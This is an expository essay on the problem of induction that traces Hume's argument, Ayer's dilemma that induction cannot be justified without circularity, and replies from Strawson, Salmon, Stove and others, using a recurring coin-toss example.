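# Ayer's dilemma about induction: can reasoning from past to future be justified without circularity?

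## Inductive inference and Hume's question

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has eaten bread all her life expects the next loaf to nourish her, and a gambler who has watched a coin land heads twenty times in a row starts to bet on heads. Almost every belief about the future depends on such reasoning, and so do the general laws of the sciences. The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies inductive inference.

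Philosophers usually trace the problem to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who set out his argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume rarely used the word "induction", and hardly anyone before the twentieth century thought he had raised a sceptical problem about it. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called the difficulty a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic and credited Hume with exposing it. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer later restated the problem as an argument that no justification of induction is possible.

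### Deductive and inductive arguments

A deductive argument is one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. For example, if every coin in this jar is copper and this coin came from the jar, then this coin is copper. Anyone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion contradicts herself.

An inductive argument uses observed cases to draw a conclusion about unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. For example, someone might conclude that a coin will land heads on its twenty-first toss because it landed heads on the first twenty. If the coin then lands tails, it is still true that the first twenty tosses were heads.

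The two arguments differ in how much the conclusion adds to the premises. Anyone who accepts that every coin in the jar is copper has already accepted that this one is, and the deduction only makes that explicit. The record of tosses covers twenty events, but the prediction is about a different one. Philosophers call arguments of the second kind "ampliative" because the conclusion has more content than the premises. This extra content makes induction useful, but it also means that the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true.

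The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that deductive invalidity is not a flaw in an inductive argument, which is supposed to give some reason for its conclusion, short of proof. The difficulty is to explain why twenty heads give us any reason to expect heads rather than tails on the next toss.

The terms "a priori", "analytic" and "synthetic" also come up often in this debate. A statement is knowable a priori if a person can know it without evidence from observation. Princeton University's course notes *The Problem of Induction* give the example that everybody knows all triangles have three sides, though nobody has inspected every triangle. Likewise, nobody needs a survey to learn that bachelors are unmarried. That statement is also analytic, meaning that it is true by the meanings of its words. "My bike tyre is flat" is synthetic because its truth depends on how the world is,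 so the owner has to look at the tyre to find out.

"A priori" concerns how someone can know a thing, and "analytic" concerns what makes it true, so a truth could in principle be one without being the other. Hume in effect denies this. He holds that thought alone can establish only truths that it would be contradictory to deny. Immanuel Kant disagreed. The disagreement matters for induction because "the next toss will land heads" is synthetic, and if Hume is right, nobody can establish it by thought alone.

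### Hume's argument

Hume's terms for this division are "relations of ideas" and "matters of fact". An example of a relation of ideas is that three times five equals half of thirty. A matter of fact is a claim whose opposite is conceivable. Hume observes in the *Enquiry* that "the sun will not rise tomorrow" is as easy to understand as the claim that it will, and no more contradictory. The senses and memory settle some matters of fact, and Hume asks what evidence people have for the rest.

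Hume's first answer is that beliefs about the unobserved rely on cause and effect. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him, and a traveller who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. Knowledge of causes comes only from experience. Adam, with perfect powers of reasoning but no experience, could not have told from the clearness of water that it would drown him. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we cannot rule out by reasoning alone that the first will bounce straight back, or that both will stop dead. Beliefs about the unobserved therefore depend on experience, which leads Hume to his main question of what conclusions from experience depend on.

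Hume uses bread as an example. Anyone can observe a loaf's colour and texture, but not whatever in it nourishes the human body, which Hume calls its "secret powers". Past meals show only that those particular loaves had the power to nourish when they were eaten. Hume asks whether it follows that the next loaf, which looks the same, has that power too. He distinguishes the statement that such objects have always had such an effect from the statement that similar-looking objects will have it in future. He grants that people may justly infer the second from the first, and asks only for the reasoning that connects them.

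In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, the section of the *Treatise* where the argument first appeared, Hume says that reasoning would have to rely on the principle that unobserved instances resemble observed ones, and that the course of nature "continues always uniformly the same". Later writers call this the uniformity principle. The conclusion about the next loaf follows from this principle and the record of past loaves. The question is then what argument supports the principle.

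Hume admits that failing to find such an argument would not show that none exists, so he proceeds by elimination. He holds that all reasoning is either demonstrative or probable. Demonstrative reasoning concerns relations of ideas and reaches conclusions nobody can deny without contradiction, while probable reasoning concerns matters of fact.

The first horn of the dilemma is that demonstrative reasoning cannot establish the uniformity principle, because a change in the course of nature is conceivable. One can imagine something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire, or trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Whatever a person can clearly conceive involves no contradiction, so no demonstration can prove it false. Likewise, it involves no contradiction for the coin to land tails on the twenty-first toss.

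On the second horn, probable reasoning cannot establish the principle either, because such reasoning already depends on it. Suppose someone argues that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far. That is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, the kind the principle was supposed to support. Hume writes that arguing this way is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

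A natural reply is to appeal to a cause behind the regularity. Bread nourished people because it has a certain power, and the coin landed heads twenty times because someone weighted it. The power and the weighting are still there, so the pattern will continue. Hume considers this reply in both books. He grants, for the sake of argument, that past effects reveal a power, then asks why anyone should expect the same power to accompany the same appearances next time. Answering that it always has raises the original question again, as does every answer of that type. Hume's point is that the belief that hidden causes will persist is itself a conclusion about the unobserved. He has not shown that there are no such causes.

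Another of Hume's points seems weaker. A hundred identical loaves, he says, give reason nothing to work on that the first did not, yet people become confident only after many trials. He cannot imagine a process of reasoning that would explain the difference. But repetition does seem to matter, since a fair coin lands heads half the time, while twenty heads in a row would be a remarkable accident. This argument, however, already assumes a good deal about how coins behave from one toss to the next.

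How much the dilemma excludes depends on what "demonstrative" and "probable" mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* takes "demonstrative" to cover all a priori reasoning and "probable" to cover all reasoning that draws on experience. This leaves no gap between the horns, because every argument either draws on observation or does not. Many writers have instead read the terms as "deductive" and "inductive", which the encyclopedia considers not quite right because a deductive argument can have a conclusion about the world if it has premises about the world. For example, "Whatever has happened twenty times will happen again; heads has happened twenty times; so heads will happen again" is a valid deduction. It doesn't solve Hume's problem, though, because its first premise is itself a claim about unobserved cases.

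Hume's argument has a gap elsewhere, though. Because the coin could conceivably land tails, nobody can prove a priori that it will land heads, but it may still be possible to prove a priori that heads is *likely*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this gap, and several of the most ambitious replies to Hume rely on it.

### What the uniformity principle needs to say

People often state the uniformity principle as "the future will resemble the past". This is too vague to use, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has been under forty on every birthday so far, but that gives her no reason to expect to be under forty on the next one. Hume remarks that nothing is as alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same because they look alike.

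If the principle means that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in every respect, it is false, as any change of season shows. If it means only that the two are alike in some respect or other, it is probably true but cannot be used to predict anything. A coin that comes up tails on the twenty-first toss is still round and still falls downwards, just as on the earlier tosses.

The Princeton University notes offer a more exact version, on which most of the regularities that a person has met with so far also hold in the rest of nature, or at least in the next case to come up. This is a claim about the observer's sample as much as about nature, because induction needs the observed part of the world to be representative of the rest. Regularity in nature would not be enough, since the regularities might be ones that nobody has come across. For example, snow might be cold in some geological periods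 and warm in others, with all human experience falling within a cold one. Nature would then follow a rule, but people who predicted that snow would always be cold would still be wrong.

Even this version does not distinguish the birthday example from the bread example, since "under forty on every birthday" is also a regularity in someone's experience. The usual remedy is to say that unobserved cases resemble observed ones *in the relevant respects*. That is the best short statement of the principle, but it gives no way to determine which respects are relevant.

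Complaints about this vagueness go back at least to the American philosopher Wesley Salmon in 1953. They weaken Hume's case less than one might expect, because his dilemma does not need the principle. It can be posed directly about an argument from twenty heads to a twenty-first. No demonstration can prove that the next toss will be heads, because tails is conceivable. An argument from experience must at some point go beyond the tosses anyone has seen, and that step needs a defence too. It is a further, nontrivial question whether the defence leads back to the same assumption, as Hume thought, or to a different one each time.

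### Three questions about induction

Arguments about induction often go wrong because the parties are answering different questions. One is the psychological question of why people reason inductively, and Hume's answer is custom, a habit of mind that repeated experience produces. Another is whether people are entitled to reason this way. Bertrand Russell warned in 1912 that mixing the two leads to hopeless confusion, and Karl Popper later made the point with an example of Russell's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In the example, a person's mental habits do not follow the rules of induction. If the only thing in favour of those rules is that human minds work that way, this person is unusual, but nobody has shown that he is irrational.

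One of Hume's own arguments shows how easily the question of what causes our inferences is confused with the question of whether they are justified. A child who has burned a hand on a candle keeps away from candles, and Hume thinks it absurd to suppose that intricate reasoning led the child to do so. This is convincing as psychology, but it has no bearing on whether the child's caution is justified. An argument that a philosopher discovered last year might still show that the caution is reasonable, even though the argument cannot have caused it.

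A separate question is which inductions are good ones. Hume's *Treatise* gives eight rules for judging causes and effects, including the rule that when two similar objects have different effects, the cause of the difference must lie in some point where they differ. The birthday case and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue" also concern this question. Progress on it need not help show that we are entitled to rely on induction at all. A sceptic can agree that some inductions are more careful than others and still ask why the careful ones should succeed in future. Conversely, a proof that induction in general is reasonable would not strengthen the inference from the woman's perfect birthday record.

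Scholars disagree about which of these questions Hume himself meant to answer. He concludes that inferences from experience "are not founded on reasoning, or any process of the understanding", and for a long time most readers took this to mean that induction is irrational. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work, in which he champions experimental science and attacks superstition. *Reason, Induction and Causation in Hume's Philosophy* (Garrett and Millican, 2011), a public dialogue, sets out two ways of removing the conflict. Don Garrett reads the conclusion as a claim in cognitive psychology, that the imagination produces inductive inferences through custom, rather than any prior reasoning producing them. On this reading, Hume does not judge whether anyone should believe the results.

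Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, argues that Hume's argument really is sceptical, in the sense that it shows induction to lack any independent rational warrant. He adds that Hume could accept this and still endorse induction wholeheartedly, because Hume regarded the demand for such a warrant as a prejudice. This reading fits well with a passage in the *Enquiry* where Hume says that he is quite satisfied as an agent, but as a philosopher wants to learn the foundation of the inference.

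The two scholars' views are closer than the labels suggest. Garrett accepts that no reasoning can support the belief that nature is uniform without already presupposing uniformity. Concluding from this that induction is unjustified requires a further premise, that an inference is unjustified unless some chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this premise explicit in its reconstruction, but Hume may never have held it.

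## Ayer's argument that no justification is possible

Ayer was 24 when he wrote *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the book that made his name. In early 1933 he had attended meetings of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, and learned the outlines of their doctrine, logical positivism. It held that a statement has literal meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested by experience. Ayer discusses induction for about a page in the second chapter, aiming to dispel the idea that natural science is not logically respectable until philosophers have solved the problem of induction.

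### The dilemma of 1936

Ayer describes the problem as how to prove that generalisations drawn from past experience will also hold in the future. For example, someone might conclude from twenty tosses that a coin always lands heads. According to Ayer, one could try to prove such a generalisation only by deducing it "either from a purely formal principle or from an empirical principle".

A formal principle is a truth of logic or mathematics. Ayer holds that such a principle is a tautology, a statement that is true because of how people use words, and that no fact about a coin can follow from it. An empirical principle is about the world, so a prediction might follow from it. But the only possible grounds for believing an empirical principle are inductive, so a person who uses it to justify induction assumes what she set out to prove.

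The first horn still holds if people combine the formal principle with the record of tosses, instead of trying to predict a coin from logic alone. A tautology is true whatever happens, so adding one to a set of premises can help a person see what they entail but cannot add to what they entail. If the formal principle and the record together entailed heads on the next toss, the record alone would entail it. It does not, since there is no contradiction in twenty heads followed by a tail.

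Hume argued for the first horn from the fact that people can conceive of a change in the course of nature. Ayer's 1936 version relies on the emptiness of tautologies, so it has the advantage of not depending on what anyone can imagine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer later came to distrust the step from what is conceivable to what is possible, because what people can conceive depends on their knowledge and powers of imagination.

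Ayer's wording of the dilemma also differs from the usual textbook version, in which a justification of induction must be either deductive or inductive. In *Language, Truth and Logic* both options are deductions, and they differ only in the premise. This matters for the deduction from "whatever has happened twenty times will happen again". The textbook version puts it on the deductive horn, although it does reach a new matter of fact. Ayer puts it on his second horn, where the objection is that nobody can support that premise without induction.

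This is close to a reading of Hume that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Samir Okasha, on which the first horn rules out valid deductions from a priori premises and the second rules out any argument with an empirical premise. Ayer's dilemma is narrower because it leaves out arguments that are not deductions. Someone might hold that reflection alone shows that twenty heads are a good but inconclusive reason to expect another. Ayer could ignore this possibility in 1936 because he had defined the problem as finding a proof, but he came back to it in 1972.

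### Why Ayer saw only two options

The two options look exhaustive because of Ayer's general view of knowledge. In his preface he follows Hume in dividing all genuine propositions into two classes. The a priori propositions of logic and mathematics are certain only because they are analytic, and they "do not make any assertion about the empirical world". All the others are hypotheses, which experience can make probable but never certain. If a sentence is not a tautology and no possible observation bears on its truth, Ayer regards it as literally senseless.

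Suppose someone proposes a principle to support induction. If no observation could bear on it, it is either a tautology or nonsense, and no prediction follows from it. If observations do bear on it, it is a hypothesis, and the only reason to believe it is experience. A justification of induction seems to need a synthetic truth knowable a priori, of the kind Kant believed in, and Ayer held throughout his career that there are none.

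The division is therefore only as secure as Ayer's empiricism, and part of that empiricism did not hold up. His test of meaningfulness proved very hard to state. Critics showed that his first version counted too many statements as meaningful. He published a revised version, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church argued that it still allowed any statement to count as meaningful. The dilemma does not need the test, however. Even if a metaphysical principle about the course of nature is meaningful, someone who relies on it must still explain how she knows it, whether by observation or without it. Ayer must still maintain that nobody knows anything about the world without observation.

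### Principles that might fill the gap

Ayer names two principles offered in support of induction. The first is the uniformity of nature, which he says is only a misleading restatement of the assumption that past experience is a reliable guide to the future. The second is the "principle of limited independent variety", from John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*. Roughly, it holds that the many properties of things arise from a limited number of underlying ones, so that properties come in clusters. If that is true, twenty heads may be strong evidence of what type of coin this is. Ayer answers that Keynes's principle also presupposes that experience is a reliable guide. After all, nobody has examined the unobserved part of nature to see whether its variety is limited too.

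He then extends the objection to every other empirical principle, so he does not have to examine them one by one. In *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956), he applies it to universal causation and laws of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that nobody can demonstrate these principles either, so they need their own justification, and using them in it would be viciously circular.

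Universal causation also gives no reason to predict heads, because a tail on the twenty-first toss would have a cause too. For that prediction, one must add that like causes have like effects and that whatever caused the first twenty heads is still at work, and these additions are the uniformity principle again. "It is a law that this coin lands heads" does entail that it will land heads next time, but the evidence for the law is the same twenty tosses. Ayer also holds that a law of nature is just a generalisation on which people rely more heavily than on others, so calling the generalisation a law gives no new information about the coin.

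Enlarging the evidence or shrinking the conclusion might close the gap between them without an extra principle for some inferences, but not for predictions. Ayer counted any factual inference as inductive if its premises do not entail its conclusion, which includes the inference from a person's sensations to the table in front of her. Naive realists enlarge the evidence by holding that she perceives the table directly. Phenomenalists shrink the conclusion by holding that talk of tables is only talk of actual and possible sensations, a reduction that Ayer once accepted but by 1956 thought had failed. Neither approach works for tomorrow's toss, because nobody can perceive it today and a statement about it is not a disguised statement about the tosses so far.

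### The nine stages of 1972

Ayer returned to the argument in a book of lectures, *Probability and Evidence*. In the passage reprinted as *Hume's Formulation of the Problem of Induction*, Ayer (1972) begins with an assumption he finds in Hume, that a person has reason to believe in something she neither perceives nor remembers only if she has reason to think it has a law-like connection with something she does perceive or remember. Ayer then sets out, in nine stages, Hume's proof that nobody can justify belief in such connections. The proof goes as follows, with the coin as the example.

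1. An inference from one matter of fact to another is never demonstrative. Ayer grants that "heads next" follows from "heads twenty times" together with "if heads twenty times, then heads next". But this conditional is itself an empirical claim, and anyone can deny it without contradiction.
2. There are no necessary connections between events. However closely someone watches the coin land heads, nothing in what she sees entails that tosses of that type will turn out the same way on other occasions. Ayer adds that better eyesight would not help, because there is no such connection to see. He thinks that the "must" in "it must land heads" has no sense.
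3. The only ground for expecting an unobserved B to accompany an observed A is therefore past experience of As and Bs together. Here the As are tosses of this coin and the Bs are heads.
4. The step from "all observed As have gone with Bs" to "all As go with Bs" is not formally valid. Nor is the more modest step to "this A will go with a B". Ayer calls the step an inductive jump.
5. To make the inference valid, one needs an extra premise to the effect that what has held good in the past will hold good in the future. This is the uniformity principle.
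6. If all reasoning about matters of fact depends on this principle, then none of it has a justification unless the principle has one. No demonstrative argument can provide it, because the principle is not a logical truth.
7. Nobody can show that the principle is even probable. A judgement of probability needs a foundation, and the only possible foundation is past experience. But to argue from past experience is to rely on the principle.
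8. Nor does it help to leave the principle out and claim only that particular inferences have probable conclusions. That judgement needs a foundation in past experience too.
9. The inferences are therefore not valid, and nobody can show without circularity that their conclusions are even probable, so they have no justification at all. People have the habit of making them, "and that is all there is to it".

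Stage 2 denies that there are necessary connections, but most of the proof needs only the weaker claim that nobody *perceives* them. A person could believe in necessary connections and still be unable to tell, from twenty tosses, whether one is at work in this coin and extends to the next toss. The stronger claim matters only against philosophers who say that we can infer a necessity because it best explains the pattern. Ayer concedes that Hume does not put the matter in the terms of stage 2. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, cites *Language, Truth and Logic* as a notable case of claiming Hume as a spiritual father and so reading twentieth-century concerns into his argument.

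The invalidity of inductive inference, in stage 4, now sounds like a commonplace, but D. C. Stove shows that it became one only recently in *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism*, a chapter in a 1973 book. In 1876 one writer still said in a manual of inductive logic that he could hardly conceive of scientists calling the best-established results of mechanics merely very probable. Stove attributes the change partly to Hume's influence and partly to Einstein, who persuaded most competent judges that some of Newton's generalisations were false despite all the evidence that had supported them.

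### Why "probably" does not escape the circle

Stage 8 of the proof deals with a natural retreat from certainty to probability. A gambler may protest that she never said the coin *will* land heads, and that she has no theory about the course of nature. She claims only that heads is probable, given the first twenty tosses. This does seem to avoid the first horn of the dilemma, since heads can be probable even though tails is conceivable.

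Ayer would ask what makes heads probable. The record alone does not, because someone who is certain that the coin is fair and the tosses independent gives heads a probability of one half on the next toss, whatever the first twenty were. The gambler therefore needs something to connect the record with the next toss. If she says that predictions like hers have usually come true, she is extending a fact about earlier predictions to a new one. If she says instead that the coin is weighted, Hume's answer to hidden causes applies too. If she then falls back again on probability and says that the weighting will probably persist, Ayer can ask what makes that probable.

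Ayer argues that the retreat also fails to free the gambler from the uniformity principle. Stage 7 concerned someone who claims that the principle itself is probable. The gambler instead tries to bypass the principle by attaching the probability directly to her prediction. Ayer replies that she must still assume the principle to base that probability on past experience.

This is a good answer to anyone whose probabilities come from experience. But the gambler could say that twenty heads make a further head probable as a matter of logic, which anyone could work out without observing anything, much as Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought. Ayer states that the foundation of a probability judgement "can lie only in our past experience", which contradicts her but gives no reason to think she is wrong. His reasons are in a 1957 article against logical probability, so stage 8 depends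 on an argument outside the nine stages. Millican points out that Hume's own argument leaves the same option open, though Millican considers the option highly questionable.

Ayer ends stage 9 by remarking that, logically, we ought to be complete sceptics. He took this to be Hume's conclusion but did not share it. In 1936 he had called the problem fictitious. In *Seeing is believing*, a review of *Probability and Evidence*, Nathan (1972) reports that Ayer defended Hume's argument as sound but denied that it gives anyone a reason for scepticism. On this view, some predictions are more credible than others by our ordinary standards, and Hume gave no logical reason to adopt different ones. Nathan replies that if we have no good reason to adopt a standard that makes all consistent predictions equally credible, we also have no reason to apply one that doesn't. The reply is fair, but it challenges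 only Ayer's response to the proof and does not affect the proof itself.

### Where the argument can be resisted

An opponent can first challenge the division of justification into two kinds. Kant denies that the division is exhaustive because he thinks some truths about the world are knowable a priori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster, who hold that inference to the best explanation is rational a priori though not deductive. The division also fails if Keynes and Carnap are right that probability is a matter of logic.

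The appeal to a general principle in stage 5 is also doubtful. The inference about the coin needs an extra premise to be valid, but the conditional from stage 1, "if heads twenty times, then heads next", would be enough. That premise has no bearing on bread or the sunrise. The uniformity principle is far stronger, and Ayer does not show that every induction depends on it. Okasha, among others, denies that it does. Ayer could answer that each premise of this kind is also an empirical claim and can be supported only by induction.

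Ayer's ban on circular arguments is broader than his reason for it justifies. In 1936 he objected that the defender of induction assumes what she is trying to prove. That is a good objection to a premise-circular argument, which has its conclusion among its premises. But suppose someone argues that induction has mostly succeeded so far and will therefore mostly succeed in future. Her premise is only about the past, and she uses induction only as the rule for inferring her conclusion about the future. Her argument is rule-circular, because it uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. The American philosopher Max Black defended such arguments as self-supporting. In stage 7 Ayer treats them as no better than premise-circular ones, without offering a separate argument for doing so.

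The last step, from "no argument" to "no justification", has drawn the most varied objections. Stove reduces Hume's reasoning to two premises, that all inductive inferences are invalid and that all invalid inferences are unreasonable. He accepts the first and rejects the second, which he calls deductivism. The charge of deductivism only partly fits Ayer, because in stages 7 and 8 he considers whether an invalid inference might still make its conclusion probable. Stove thinks it can, because some invalid arguments are more conclusive than others, which he regards as the basic thesis of logical probability. He therefore disagrees with Ayer mainly about stage 8.

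Isaiah Berlin had discussed every point of *Language, Truth and Logic* with Ayer and disagreed with much of it. In *Induction and Hypothesis* (1937), he accepts that one can ask for a logical guarantee at each step of a deduction, but he thinks it is the fallacy of rationalism to ask for the same guarantee in inductive reasoning merely because people call the results of both "knowledge". P. F. Strawson later made a related argument that the problem of induction rests on a conceptual misunderstanding.

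In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, David Papineau is willing to grant the sceptic that no argument can justify induction without circularity. He holds that a person knows something if her belief is true and comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, even if she cannot show that the process is reliable. The first horn then proves only that induction would fail in some possible worlds, which does not matter if it is reliable in this one. On this view, the gambler could know that the coin will land heads without being able to answer Ayer.

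## Views that induction has no justification or needs none

Some philosophers accept Ayer's dilemma. They agree that nobody can justify the step from twenty heads to a twenty-first without circularity, but deny that we should therefore stop expecting heads. Ayer himself and P. F. Strawson thought the demand for a justification was confused. Hume thought the expectation comes from instinct rather than argument, and Karl Popper thought science had never used induction.

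### Ayer's "fictitious" problem

In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer called his two options the only ways of approaching the problem "on the assumption that it is a genuine problem". Neither option works, so he gave up the assumption. He argued that a genuine problem must have at least a possible solution, and that the problem of induction is fictitious because it has none.

This argument relies on the positivist idea that a question has meaning only if something could settle it. But a problem can be genuine even if it is unsolvable. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one. Their question was still meaningful, and its answer was no. Similarly, if Ayer proved that nobody can justify induction, then the answer to whether anyone can is no, as the sceptic said.

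Ayer had a better argument in the same passage. He admitted that the past success of scientific procedure does not logically guarantee its future success, but he thought it a mistake to demand a guarantee where none is possible. He argued that it is not irrational to do without one, because letting past experience guide us is part of what we mean by "rational".

The philosopher Margaret MacDonald defended a similar view in 1937, arguing that deductive and inductive knowledge are "knowledge" in two different senses. Berlin replied in *Induction and Hypothesis*. He agreed that there is no guarantee, but thought she had dismissed the problem too easily. Even without a guarantee, we can still ask what makes one belief about the unobserved more rational than another, and Berlin placed that question "foremost among the unsolved problems of philosophy".

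Berlin also attacked MacDonald's criterion for inductive knowledge. As he describes it, a person knows a generalisation if she has carried out certain tests and is now so sure of it that she no longer looks for further evidence. He replied that, by this criterion, people once knew that the earth was flat and that a dragon sometimes swallowed the sun. His examples concern knowledge, but they are also a problem for anyone who defines rational belief by how people actually form beliefs.

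In *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956) Ayer relied mainly on the argument that calling induction irrational requires a standard of rationality that induction fails to meet, but induction helps to set that standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the best we can do is admit the gap between evidence and conclusion and describe how people actually justify such inferences. He responded similarly to scepticism about knowledge in general. The sceptic holds that nobody knows anything unless error is impossible, and Ayer thought we should reject this standard because a person can have the right to be sure even when she could be wrong.

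Ayer's 1956 argument rests only on the claim that there is no higher standard by which anyone could condemn induction, so it does not depend on unanswerable questions being meaningless.

### Strawson on whether the law is legal

Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, had already given the fullest version of this view in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952). He held more generally that sceptical attacks on our basic concepts are "spurious and unwarranted", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Peter Frederick Strawson*.

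Strawson begins his argument with ordinary questions about particular inferences. Suppose a friend asks someone why she believes that all *f*s are *g*. She answers that in wide and varied experience she has come across innumerable *f*s and never one that was not *g*. Strawson thinks most people would find this answer satisfactory. Similarly, a gambler has better grounds for expecting heads if several people threw the coin on different surfaces than if one practised hand threw it twenty times.

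A philosopher may then ask whether inductive standards as a whole are justified. Strawson compares this to asking whether a whole legal system is legal. We can find out whether an act is legal by consulting the law of the land, but he argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the whole system is legal: "For to what legal standards are we appealing?"

Strawson supports the comparison with two claims that he holds to be analytic, or true by virtue of meaning. The first is that a reasonable person proportions her belief to the strength of the evidence. The second is that, other things being equal, the evidence for a generalisation is stronger when there are more favourable cases and their circumstances are more varied. On this view, asking whether it is reasonable to rely on induction is like asking whether it is reasonable to be reasonable. Someone who wants a deductive proof is asking Strawson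 to show that induction is a kind of deduction, which it is not. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly challenged the sceptic to say what would be grounds for a belief about the future if facts about the past are not.

Strawson holds that the success of induction depends on what the world is like, but its rationality does not. *Vindicating Strawson* (Hutcheson 1985) draws attention to his argument for this distinction. If every regularity people have observed broke down tomorrow, their predictions would fail. After enough failures, though, it would be reasonable to expect more disorder, and that expectation would itself be inductive. Strawson therefore regards the question "What must the universe be like for induction to be rational?" as a muddle of two questions.

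### The objection that rational need not mean likely to be true

Laurence BonJour objects that Strawson answers a different question from Hume's. Hume asked whether we have any reason to think that the conclusion of an inductive inference is likely to be true. Showing that the inference conforms to our standards does not give us such a reason, and Strawson himself treats the future success of induction as a separate, factual matter.

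Wesley Salmon's *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957) had identified this difficulty earlier, using a distinction from Herbert Feigl. To *validate* an inference is to show that accepted rules permit it, while to *vindicate* a rule is to show that using it is a good way to achieve some purpose. Similarly, a belief can be reasonable in the sense that accepted rules permit it, or in the sense that the believer used a method well suited to reaching the truth. "It is reasonable to be reasonable" is a tautology only if the word keeps the same sense throughout. Hume's argument is a reason to doubt the common assumption that a belief reasonable in one sense is always reasonable in the other. If we ignore that doubt, Salmon writes, we learn only that people who use induction may call themselves reasonable.

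The comparison with law supports Salmon here. It is pointless to ask whether a legal system is legal, but we can sensibly ask whether it is just or keeps the peace. Likewise, a person can accept that induction sets our standard of evidence and still ask whether that standard helps us find out what will happen.

Salmon's *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1966) makes the objection more precise by comparing three rules for estimating how often something will happen in the long run:

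- Induction by enumeration takes the observed frequency as the estimate. If *m* of *n* tosses landed heads, the estimate for heads is *m*/*n*.
- The a priori rule ignores the record and divides the total equally among the *k* possible outcomes, so the estimate is 1/*k*.
- The counter-inductive rule takes the frequency with which the outcome did *not* occur, (*n* − *m*)/*n*.

After twenty heads in twenty tosses, the first rule predicts that the coin will always land heads, the second that it will land heads half the time, and the third that it will never land heads. What counts as evidence also depends on the rule. The twenty heads support a prediction of heads under the first rule, are irrelevant under the second and count against heads under the third. Someone who had grown up using the third rule could say, with as much right as Strawson, that following it is what "being reasonable" means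 in her language. Salmon concludes that if we have no further reason to prefer our rule, empirical knowledge is ultimately a matter of convention.

Salmon did not think that the three rules are equally good. He pointed out in 1957 that a simple counter-inductive rule leads to contradictions. If each face of a die has come up in a sixth of the throws so far, the rule predicts that each will come up in five-sixths of future throws, which is impossible. Other counter-inductive rules avoid this problem, but Salmon believed that they were demonstrably inferior too. He argued that this inferiority has to be demonstrated, and that appealing to the meaning of the word "evidence" doesn't demonstrate it.

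Hutcheson thinks that this treats Strawson unfairly. He agrees that the argument from the meaning of "reasonable" would fail on its own, but notes that Strawson expected readers to find it merely verbal and gave other arguments. One concerns rival methods of prediction, such as guessing. Nobody has a reason to rely on guessing if it fails, and if it succeeds, its record is inductive support for it. So accepting or rejecting any method requires induction. Hutcheson adds a premise and concludes that if any method succeeds, induction does. Salmon favoured this pragmatic kind of defence, and Hutcheson infers that the disagreement between Salmon and Strawson is largely verbal.

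But this reply gives Salmon most of what he wanted, because it defends induction by comparing its chances of success with those of other methods, rather than by appealing to the meaning of "reasonable". The argument about a chaotic world also fails to prove that induction is rational everywhere. In such a world, a counter-inductivist would notice that most regularities had failed and expect the next one to hold. Strawson could call her unreasonable only by inductive standards. He is probably right that people use "reasonable" correctly when they apply it to the gambler who expects heads, but a sceptic can agree with that.

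### How Ayer's view had changed by 1972

Ayer came to respect the problem more as he grew older. In *On Scientific Method* (1959), he wrote that Hume's argument "still stands in possession of the field", and that work on probability had not answered it. In the later *Probability and Evidence*, he called the argument one of the most brilliant examples of philosophical reasoning there has ever been.

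According to Nathan, Ayer would once have hinted that doubting the rationality of our normal standards is self-contradictory, just like doubting that all actresses are women. By 1972 he claimed only that Hume had given no logical reason to change those standards, so he no longer accused the sceptic of talking nonsense.

This is easier to defend than the 1936 verdict, but it establishes less for Ayer. Salmon's counter-inductivist could say the same about her own standards, since Hume's argument gives her no logical reason to change them either.

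### Hume on custom

Hume thought that his question made sense, and he argued that no reasoning takes people from past cases to future ones. In a passage of the *Enquiry* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that "some other principle of equal weight and authority" must do so, which he identifies as custom or habit. When someone who has always found flame and heat together sees another flame, custom leads her to expect heat. Hume compares this expectation to the love we feel for someone who does us good. He thinks that we can't help either response, and that both are "natural instincts" which no reasoning can produce or prevent.

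Custom also explains why repetition matters. Even if reason can infer no more from a hundred identical loaves than from one, the repetition can strengthen a habit. The gambler may expect nothing in particular after two heads, but after twenty she thinks of heads whenever someone picks up the coin.

Hume thought people were better off forming expectations by instinct than by reasoning, because reasoning is slow and prone to error. He described the agreement between our expectations and the course of nature as a kind of "pre-established harmony". He also thought scepticism could do no practical damage, since nature "will always maintain her rights" and people will go on making inferences whatever philosophers discover.

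If Hume is right that we can't help reasoning inductively, nobody deserves blame for expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish her. But being unable to avoid a belief is not evidence that it is true. Our expectations have agreed with nature so far, and inferring that they will continue to is another induction.

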